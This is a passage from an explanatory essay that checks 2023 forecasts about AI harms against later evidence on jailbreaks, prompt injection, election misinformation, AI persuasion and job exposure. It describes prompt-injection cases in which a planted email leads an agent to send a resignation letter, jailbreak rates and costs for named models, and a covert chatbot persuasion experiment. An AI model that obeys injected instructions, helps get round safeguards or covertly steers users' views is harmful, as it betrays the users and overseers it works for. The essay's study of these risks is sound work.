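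In April, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) argued to programmers in *Prompt injection* that how much an attack matters depends on what the model can do. He tricked a translation tool into talking like a pirate, which was harmless. But an assistant that reads and sends email might obey a stranger's message telling it to forward private correspondence and delete the evidence.

Willison knew of no defence that worked every time. Plenty of filters stopped about 95% of attacks, but he thought this was not enough, since attackers would look for the remaining 5% and share what they found. A translation tool that works 95% of the time is useful because its failures are more or less random, not sought out by an attacker. Willison suggested that assistants show people each email before sending it, but admitted that attackers could trick people too.

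### Jailbreaks after 2023

The UK AI Security Institute worked with leading companies to test their safeguards and found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. The answers the institute extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute's report focuses on models released up to October 2025.

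The same tests showed that some safeguards had become much better. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the earlier system, but more than 7 hours to invent a new one that worked on the later system. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. It credited the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as new safety training and programs that monitor conversations as they happen.

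This comparison covers only two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't establish a general trend. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, contrasted 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. People who download a model can remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer can't patch their copies.

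In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, reported how well four leading models resisted jailbreaks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into complete jailbreaks, 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. They tested these with requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

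| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical lower limit. If a universal jailbreak exists for these two models, finding it with FAR.AI's method would probably cost at least that much. None of the figures is a market price.

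FAR.AI's zeros are consistent with the institute's record of breaking every system it tested, because the two groups considered different kinds of attacker. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are often the most powerful kind, while the institute's experts could spend hours developing new attacks. The zeros therefore mean that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no easy universal jailbreak of the kind FAR.AI tested, though a patient expert might still have found one.

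The claim that jailbreaks would persist held up by a fair criterion, since independent testers could still find universal jailbreaks in leading models more than three years later. The institute's result also covers systems with separate monitoring programs, which Wolf and colleagues' theorem leaves out. The stricter claim that every leading model has a universal jailbreak was true of every system the institute tested, but is unsettled for the two that resisted FAR.AI.

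The claim that developers cannot make jailbreaks difficult was wrong, at least for the best-defended models. None of the 2023 papers stated it so flatly, and Wolf and colleagues proved that better-aligned models take longer prompts to jailbreak, though only slightly longer ones. Still, the papers were pessimistic, and some specialists agreed. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave, who has worked on such attacks for a decade, doubted until recently that anyone could build effective defences. Wei and colleagues were right that simple filters can be beaten, but layers of imperfect safeguards added a lot of work for attackers.

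How much this matters depends on the attacker. A day of expert work or $14,000 would put off most lone amateurs, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. An attacker can also choose the weakest model that is good enough for the job. In July 2026, that attacker could get a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for $58, or one limited to cyberattacks for $24. Anyone who judges cost by the leading model that is cheapest to jailbreak would conclude that the pessimists were still right.

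The low prices seem to reflect company choices more than any technical limit. FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. Newer models were not automatically safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other areas.

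Strong safeguards on the leading models can also delay misuse. The institute expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach models without safeguards. Even a year or two of delay gives governments and companies a chance to prepare.

### Prompt injection after 2023

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in 2025 that prompt injection may never be fixed. Two years earlier, it had said that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In an SQL injection, an attacker types commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form, and the database carries them out. Programmers eventually learned to keep commands and data strictly apart, and the attack is now rare.

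In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the NCSC, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two was dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently and so can separate them, but a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, so there is no boundary to enforce. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give less weight to instructions inside a document, or by marking which text is data. David C thought it very possible that nothing would ever stop the attacks completely. The NCSC's 2023 remark was too vague to count as a forecast, but anyone who took it as a sign that prompt injection would be fixed in a similar way to SQL injection was too optimistic.

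David C mainly advised limiting what a deceived model can do. While an assistant is reading a stranger's email, for example, it should have no more power over the user's accounts than the stranger has. The idea came from an online exchange between Willison and another developer. It protects people by making the assistant less useful, roughly the trade-off that had frustrated Willison in 2023.

OpenAI reached much the same conclusion that month. Its Atlas browser has an agent mode, in which a model reads web pages and clicks and types for the user. Soon after Atlas launched in October 2025, security researchers manipulated the agent with a few words hidden in a document. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find such weaknesses before criminals did. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security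 For ChatGPT Atlas* recounts a test in which this attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter. This closely resembles Willison's April 2023 scenario.

OpenAI trained the next version against attacks like this one, but still told users that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web (Fortune, 2025). The admission is good evidence because OpenAI sells the product and would have gained from saying the opposite. Its hope of making attacks steadily harder, also quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, needs outside confirmation.

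Greshake and colleagues and Willison were therefore right that prompt injection would persist, and about why. It is still unclear whether developers can make it expensive. FAR.AI's prices don't show this, because they apply to people who misuse a model themselves, not to outsiders who hijack someone else's assistant.

### Whether the attacks cause serious harm

Most of the evidence so far concerns what jailbreaks make possible, not the harm they have caused. Showing that they cause serious harm would require a case in which an attacker did real damage that they could not have done without the jailbreak. Timm and colleagues list grave cases of misuse, including lone attackers who used models to plan shootings and bombings, and states that used them to carry out cyberattacks. But they don't say whether any of these attackers needed a jailbreak. Some may have asked questions that looked innocent,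 or used a downloaded model with no safeguards.

In mid-2026, companies were still working out how to measure the seriousness of a jailbreak. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Anthropic was developing a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others that would judge a jailbreak by its consequences as well as by whether it worked. The UK AI Security Institute had similarly said of its own tests that a model answering a request does not show that a novice could use the answer.

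Demonstrations of prompt injection are realistic, but evidence of the large-scale damage that Greshake and colleagues warned of is harder to find. In December 2025, David C still wrote that a wave of breaches "may follow" if companies built AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

Both claims about serious harm are still unresolved. A few years without such harm would be little reassurance, because attacks can peak long after a weakness is discovered. Programmers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases. Assistants with access to people's email, files and money have been in use for much less time.

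## Floods of false content and their effect on elections

In February 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, reported a jailbreak of Bing's chat mode in *The threat of automated misinformation is only getting worse*. Bing refused simple requests for misinformation, but Shawn Oakley, who tested models for Marcus, got around the refusal with a paragraph-long prompt built from well-known tricks. Bing then wrote a false story that appeared to have references. Marcus and his critics disagreed mainly about what would happen once anyone could make such material for almost nothing.

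### Forecasts of a flood

Marcus made some of the boldest forecasts. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, he wrote in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* that such models were "almost certain to flood society with a tidal wave of misinformation". In April 2023, he said in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the information apocalypse looms, expert says* that "we're about to enter an information apocalypse". He also suggested in Communications of the ACM that "cesspools" of machine-made fake websites might become the biggest threat Google had ever faced, because a search engine that returns only junk is worthless.

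On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton feared that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". In the *Times* sentence, which Truth or Fiction reprinted, he also expected the internet to be "flooded with false photos, videos and text", but the *Times* did not put those words in quotation marks, so they may be the reporter's. Hinton gave no date and no way to measure what an average person knows, so his remark is too vague to score, but the expectation of a flood can still be tested.

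Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of social media companies, gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" on 9 March 2023. In it, Raskin said that "2024 will be the last human election". He meant that people would still hold office as figureheads, but the side with more computing power would win. AI would write the messages, test them on the whole population and run bots that would spend the next six years befriending voters to persuade them.

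Raskin called 2024 the last election of the old kind, so the absence of the predicted change that year doesn't make him wrong. The first presidential election that can test the claim is in 2028. The prediction is unresolved, although experiments have already tested part of the mechanism.

Raskin also said that 2023 was "the year that all content-based verification breaks", meaning that nobody could authenticate a voice, video or document from its content. This prediction failed, mainly because he said "all". For example, a picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread in May 2023 could be identified as fake because its fence bars blurred into each other. The Connector's newsletter *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* called the remark hyperbole at the time, but agreed that voice cloning would give scammers a powerful tool. In a television interview posted as *AI ‘race to recklessness’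 could have dire consequences*, Raskin added that by the next election people would be unable to tell real from fake. That prediction is too vague to score because he didn't specify which people, which fakes or how often.

The most careful forecast came from researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, studied covert or deceptive campaigns to shift public opinion. They had gathered 30 experts for a workshop in October 2021 and published their conclusions in January 2023. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for such campaigns, and listed the changes they thought possible:

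- Cheaper text could attract more propagandists, and more varied ones, and give an advantage to firms that run campaigns for hire.
- Campaigns could grow larger and adopt new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time.
- Foreign propagandists could write more convincingly for cultures they didn't know well.
- Investigators often catch campaigns because the same text appears in many places. A model can word every post differently.

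Goldstein and colleagues didn't forecast how much AI-generated propaganda would change people's minds. They pointed out that a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distribution and an audience that believes the message. They also listed open questions, including when the public would get easy-to-use writing tools, which had already happened with the release of ChatGPT a few weeks before they published.

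### Where the 90% figure came from

Articles and talks throughout 2023 repeated the prediction that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. The prediction predates ChatGPT. Europol, the European Union's police agency, included it in a report on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) that was in the news by April 2022. In the passage that Harrison quoted in *Experts*, Europol said experts estimated that "as much as 90 percent of online content" may be synthetic by 2026.

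Europol's figure was a second-hand expert guess, not a measurement. Pierznik (2022) noted in a September blog post, *We're all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight*, that the report drew on other books and articles. The guess also came before the public had access to the tools that were expected to make it come true.

The guess also changed as people repeated it. Europol wrote "as much as" and "may", which would be consistent with almost any outcome, but Harrison's article was headlined "90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". Europol also defined synthetic media as anything "generated or manipulated" with AI, which could include a photograph that a phone had sharpened automatically. It expected most of this media to be harmless, made for games or to improve services, but many people who quoted the figure as a warning about lies left that out.

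Europol worded the forecast too vaguely to score, but the popular version can be scored and was wrong. About half of new web articles are machine-written, according to the best available measurement.

### The argument from demand and distribution

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticised the pause letter, expected no flood of effective propaganda. In March 2023 someone leaked Meta's LLaMA, then the most capable model that anyone could download, and they responded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*. They knew of no documented malicious use of such models outside a research study, but of plenty of careless or lazy use, such as homework cheating, search spam and a science-fiction magazine overrun with machine-written submissions. They said that if reports of malicious use stayed absent over the following months, people should rethink the risk.

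That October, three researchers who study communication and belief set out the fullest version of the argument. According to Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, fears about AI and misinformation were "overblown". Combined with a point about distribution that Narayanan and Kapoor also made, their reasoning goes like this:

1. False stories are already plentiful, free and easy to find, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small and very active minority consumes most of them.
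2. People in this minority don't have better access to falsehoods than anyone else. They tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they look for stories that fit what they already think. Almost any story with the right message will do, so they seldom run short.
3. Attention is limited. A new false story mostly competes with older ones for the same readers.
4. Reaching everyone else takes followers, money or a trusted outlet, and AI makes none of these cheaper.
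5. Even a huge fall in the cost of writing falsehoods should therefore raise the number that people see only slightly.

The fake picture of the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market because a Twitter account with a blue check mark posted it and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (June 2023) that an artist could have made a better fake in ten minutes.

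Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that better or more personal falsehoods would matter much, because Photoshop had long made convincing fakes possible and better writing tools would help honest journalists too. They estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news before it could "tip the scales", because people consume far more reliable news. If people read 50 reliable stories for every false one, the appeal of false stories would have to rise 50 times as much to offset the extra reading of reliable ones.

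But the point at which people read as much false news as true news is an odd threshold. If 1% of the news people read is false, a fivefold increase would take it to nearly 5%, which many people would already call a serious problem. The calculation shows that false news won't easily overtake true news, but it shows very little about the effects of smaller increases.

Another weakness is that the three authors relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, as they acknowledged. They also set aside, in a footnote, the possibility that chatbots could befriend people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". In March, by contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor had described personalised conversation as probably the biggest threat from LLMs, for both disinformation and fraud.

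The step about distribution is also weaker for some platforms. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observed that a video's reach on TikTok depends on what it shows and hardly at all on who posted it. The platform will recommend a machine-made video if people watch it, and some had already drawn tens of millions of views by mid-2023, so making content and distributing it are almost the same problem on TikTok.

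*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a rival explanation for why deceptive deepfakes were rarer than journalists and fact-checkers had expected. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because secret fakes carried legal and reputational risks. Deepfakes should stay marginal even as the tools improve if distribution is the constraint, but they could spread quickly once politicians stop being embarrassed if the constraint is fear of punishment and embarrassment. The 2024 elections are consistent with both explanations, but the 2026 American midterms begin to distinguish between them.

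### Volume

The number of machine-written websites grew. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 sites in May 2023 that seemed to be written almost entirely by AI. By May 2025 it had counted 1,271 AI-written sites with little or no human oversight. Part of the increase is presumably due to NewsGuard searching more thoroughly, and machine-written sites don't necessarily publish false content. Many of them exist to make money from advertising, which is close to what Marcus predicted about fake websites.

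The broadest measurement comes from Graphite, a digital marketing firm that took a random sample of more than 65,000 web articles and judged that AI had written over half of them, according to the fact-checking site Lenz. UTS (2026) lists two Graphite titles, the earlier "More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans" and the more cautious "AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans".

Any such figure depends on the program that decides which articles are machine-written. Graphite reported that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. Suppose the detector flags exactly half of a sample. The true share of AI articles, t, then satisfies

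0.994t + 0.042(1 − t) = 0.50

which gives t ≈ 0.48. On these error rates the correction is small, but the rates come from clean examples. An article that a person drafted and a model polished fits neither category, and newer models may be harder to catch. Early detectors were much worse. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in 2023 that OpenAI's own missed about three-quarters of AI-written text, so it would have reported a true share of one half as not much over an eighth, plus false alarms.

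Most of the AI articles in Graphite's sample were news updates, how-to guides, lifestyle pieces, reviews and product descriptions. Some of this content is surely wrong, since LLMs hallucinate, but nobody has shown that most of it is. According to Digital Watch's *AI slop’s meteoric rise and the impact of synthetic content in 2026*, three dictionary and language bodies chose "slop" as their word of the year in December 2025, and the word suits this material because it is more often worthless than deceptive.

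European fact-checkers see a similar mixture. A November brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) describes invented sob stories that earn money from people's sympathy and fake pictures of real events such as the theft at the Louvre. It also describes propaganda, including a video of supposed Polish soldiers saying that drones that had entered Polish airspace were Ukrainian.

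Marcus's prediction of a tidal wave of misinformation was partly right. Machines now produce much more material, but the evidence doesn't show that most of it is misinformation. A stricter test is whether the false or propagandistic share of a major channel at least doubled after 2022, with machines making most of the extra items. This is still unknown because researchers would have to check the truth of a large random sample from 2022 and a later year, and so far they have only checked whether people or machines wrote the material.

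### Reach

#### The 2024 elections

Researchers had more opportunity to look for AI in elections around the world in 2024 than in any earlier year. The magazine *WIRED* kept a database of known cases. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan sorted all 78 cases in the database by whether the maker meant to deceive.

Of the 78 cases, 39 were not deceptive. In 19 of 22 cases of campaigning, candidates or their supporters seemed to be improving their own material, for example by translating a speech. A Californian candidate with laryngitis talked to voters using a cloned voice and told them it was cloned. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government.

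For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the two estimated that an actor, an impersonator or a photo editor could have done the same job for no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, which found crude fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI fakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

This is good evidence that AI did not transform political deception in 2024, though Kapoor and Narayanan were in effect assessing their own forecast. They acknowledged that the database might be missing many cases. A separate list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, which is still very few for a year of elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost comparison also would not detect a campaign that depended on quantity, because a few hundred dollars per video is trivial for one video but prohibitive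 for ten thousand.

Organisations using other methods reached similar conclusions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers examine only a small selection of posts, but the true share would have to be many times higher to count as a flood.

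The year's most famous deepfake was a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that it took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated it. This supports *Generative Propaganda*'s emphasis on legal risk at least as well as it supports the argument about demand. The false stories that dominated the final weeks of the campaign, about immigrants eating pets and hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

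The experience changed some people's minds. In late 2023, Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, criticised "AI minimizers" for denying the danger of deepfakes. By April 2024, he was comparing AI's contribution to misinformation to a snowball landing in the ocean, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet*.

For 2024, then, the forecast of a flood failed on reach, and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of no tidal wave held up.

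#### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI far more openly. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports both figures. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in emphasizing disorder in American elections, but Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported the same 2026 total.

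The reported figures show an increase of about 2,700 times. Some of that may come from closer monitoring, but according to the project, its 2026 figure was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect.

According to Walker, Republican campaigns paid for the vast majority of these ads, which placed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Xinhua describes one in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate, laughs over cards with slogans such as "Death to America". Republicans were also targets. One ad showed a candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, also reports the use of defaced Bibles as props. Many of the ads carried no notice that AI had made them.

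This weakens the simplest version of the argument from distribution, because a campaign with an advertising budget can already reach an audience, and cheap production lets it show that audience things that never happened. It also suggests that *Generative Propaganda* was right that social and legal consequences matter. Fake photographs were already cheap to make in 2024, but campaigns spent almost nothing on AI ads. By 2026 much better video tools were available, and candidates also seemed less afraid of the consequences. We can't tell from the spending figures which of these changes mattered more.

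*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an operation that OpenAI said it had stopped. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing seemed so authentic that legitimate outlets published it.

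In this operation, the stories were distributed because they were well written. Goldstein and colleagues had expected models to be useful to propagandists and to help them write for unfamiliar audiences, and their main judgement was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that nobody could point to a malicious use was accurate in March 2023 but is now out of date. Almost 100 stories is still a small number, though, and OpenAI could detect the operation because the operatives used its product. It could not have observed them in the same way if they had run a downloaded model.

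Companies' safeguards did not prevent much of this. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. The chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but people could still use them to make fake election images. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) summarises similar tests in which several chatbots produced photorealistic images of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

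This evidence does not show that machine-made falsehoods got 5% of all views of political content on any major channel. American midterm campaigns spend billions of dollars on advertising, so $137 million is probably a few per cent of the total at most, and not every AI ad was deceptive. Reach was clearly much greater than in 2024, but whether it amounted to a flood is still an open question.

### Effect

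Election results are weak evidence of whether AI ads worked, because nobody knows what the margins would have been without them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that traditional influences had overshadowed AI in 2024. That is plausible, but a small effect would be hard to detect in the results.

Experiments can assign people to different messages and so measure the difference directly. Two from 2026 bear on the forecasts.

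In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In his March 2023 talk, Raskin had described a system he called AlphaPersuade, which would train by arguing against itself until it was "better than any known human at persuasion". AI did overtake the experts, but Raskin was wrong to suggest that the technology of 2023 could already do so, or at least nobody showed that it could.

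Simon, Altay and Mercier look less accurate on this point. They wrote that messages tailored by LLMs often had limited persuasive effects, which fairly summarized the studies available in 2023. But those studies mostly tested written messages, and in a conversation the model can find out why a person disagrees and respond to that reason.

The second experiment tested whether a chatbot could do this in secret. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) studied 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade the user.

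An effect of 21 points from one conversation is very large for political persuasion, and it contradicts the view that people are too stubborn for AI to persuade. But the effect depends on people taking part in the conversation. Researchers can recruit people to do that, while a campaign has to find volunteers, many of whom will already agree with it. So the demand argument still holds in a narrower form. AI can be very persuasive to people who give it their attention, but that attention is still scarce.

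The 1-point result is evidence against Raskin's scenario in which bots slowly win voters over through friendship, but it isn't conclusive. Eight weeks is much shorter than six years, the topic came up only some of the time, and people used the assistant for chores rather than friendship. A 1-point effect could also matter if a company with hundreds of millions of users pushed all of them in the same direction before a close election. That danger differs from the one most people described in 2023 because it requires no flood of content or outside propagandist. It would only take a company, or someone with control over its model, willing to deceive the company's customers.

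The claim that machine-made falsehood would measurably change beliefs or votes is therefore still open for elections. In experiments, AI clearly has the ability.

### Harms that these measures miss

The counts above include only fakes that somebody noticed and recorded. Journalists and fact-checkers mostly look at public posts in widely spoken languages. A cloned voice message shared in a family chat group, or a false story in a language with few fact-checkers, may never enter a database. Simon, Altay and Mercier could not rule out larger effects in poorer countries, where they had less evidence. Low counts from those countries would be weak evidence of safety.

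Election studies also tend to leave out fraud and sexual images, whose harm depends little on distribution. Four of the 78 cases in the *WIRED* database were financial scams using politicians' faces, and Kapoor and Narayanan set them aside as a separate problem. In June 2023 they had already named voice-cloning scams and non-consensual intimate images as the two areas where AI gave wrongdoers something new.

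The 2024 elections don't show that deepfakes are mostly harmless, because deepfakes used for fraud or fake intimate images can do serious harm without reaching many people. In one scam, an employee sent €220,000 to a foreign account because he thought he was obeying his boss. In another, the parents of a 39-year-old paid 21,000 Canadian dollars to cover their son's supposed legal fees. A fake intimate image can ruin someone's life even if only a few colleagues see it. As of 2019, 96% of the deepfakes shared online were pornographic, and over 90% of the victims were women.

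Forecasters who predicted a flood of false content paid less attention to voters who ask a chatbot about an election. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, reported by Xinhua, one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary, though only 1% called AI their most credible source. Campaign groups on the left and right now study how to change chatbots' answers about their candidates. An error or planted claim in those answers would reach people who had asked for the information, so no one would need to distribute it. Chatbots' weaknesses also matter more when voters consult them. Ahmed found that most chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

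Trust is even harder to measure. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a real recording as AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worried about this as much as about voters believing fakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued that the tactic doesn't need AI, since Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years earlier. They thought its success depended more on partisanship and on how much people already trusted the speaker.

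Attempts to protect people from false content can also add to distrust. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of labels that certify where a picture came from. The labels made people question doctored images, but in some cases also made them distrust genuine images that had no label. The Daily Beast describes some evidence that alarm about deepfakes itself lowers confidence in elections. If trust has fallen since 2023, it will be difficult to tell how much of the fall came from fakes and how much from warnings about them.

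## Job losses

The pause letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones. Journalists covering this question most often cited figures from two March 2023 studies, 80% of American workers and 300 million jobs worldwide. Both figures measure task exposure, which is the potential for AI to affect the tasks in a job. Neither study predicted how many people would lose their jobs, or when.

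### Counting exposed tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the 80% figure. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They started from O*NET, a US database that describes 1,016 occupations through 19,265 tasks, such as cashing cheques or monitoring a computer system for problems. They then took three steps:

1. **Rate the tasks.** A task had direct exposure if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. It had indirect exposure if ChatGPT alone couldn't do this but software built on top of an LLM could. All other tasks had no exposure. People made one set of ratings and GPT-4 made another.
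2. **Score the occupations.** In the main measure, a directly exposed task counted in full and an indirectly exposed task counted as half. Core tasks had twice the weight of supplementary ones.
3. **Count the workers.** Government employment figures gave the number of people in each occupation.

On this measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

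The second number depends heavily on the weight given to indirect exposure, which the main measure counts at half. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two directly exposed and four indirectly, its score is 40% on that measure. It would be 20% if only direct exposure counted and 60% if indirect exposure counted in full. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but up to 49% did when all the software that could be built on LLMs was included. The half weight was a rough allowance for the extra investment that such software would need.

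Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Their raters knew LLMs well but didn't know most of the occupations they were judging. The method ignored how much each task mattered to the job, so it rated barbers as fairly exposed. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on only about two-thirds of the ratings behind the main measure. The measure also doesn't distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them.

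In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs used a similar method to reach the 300 million figure. They judged that generative AI could perform 13 of the 39 types of work activity in O*NET, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale, such as working out the interest cost of a new building. They excluded jobs done largely outdoors or by hand, and estimated that AI could automate a quarter of work in the United States. Extending the method to other countries gave 18% of the world's work, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

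The total counts full-time equivalents, so four office workers who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI add one job to it, even if all four stay employed. To illustrate what might happen to actual jobs, Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace workers only where at least half the work was exposed. Under that assumption, AI would replace 7% of American jobs, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. They expected most displaced workers to find other work eventually.

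Press coverage left out much of this. SHRM's *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block* (2023) reported that 300 million jobs "could be eliminated", and Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* said they "could be lost". SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) added a time frame, "over the next decade". The Goldman economists had written that the timing was hard to predict. They used a ten-year period for productivity gains, but it began only once about half of businesses had adopted the technology. The electric motor and the personal computer reached that point about 20 years after they were invented.

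### Why exposure doesn't determine employment

Suppose a translation agency employs 100 people for 40 hours a week, and they spend half that time on tasks that an LLM lets them do twice as fast. The same work now takes each of them 30 hours, so 75 people could do all of it.

Whether the agency keeps 75 people depends on its customers. If wages are its only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its prices fall by 25% and customers may order more. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, e. When e is 1, customers order just enough extra to keep their total spending the same. The number of workers the agency needs is then

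N = 100 × 0.75^(1 − e)

| Elasticity (e) | Work ordered (before = 100) | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 115 | 87 |
| 1 | 133 | 100 |
| 2 | 178 | 133 |

The same exposure score is therefore compatible with jobs falling by a quarter or growing by a third. A real agency might keep the saving as profit instead of cutting its prices, in which case demand would not grow. Its translators might also spend some of the saved time checking the model's work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that 85% of Danish chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks at work.

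An earlier exposure measure gives more reason for caution. Economists once rated about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily, according to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026).

### Forecasts with a deadline

A few people made testable predictions about actual jobs. The World Economic Forum's *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalization* (2023) predicted that employers would create 69 million jobs and eliminate 83 million over five years. The net loss of 14 million would be 2% of employment in a group of 673 million workers. The Forum based this on a survey of 803 companies with 11.3 million employees, according to Information Age's *A quarter of all jobs will change within five years*.

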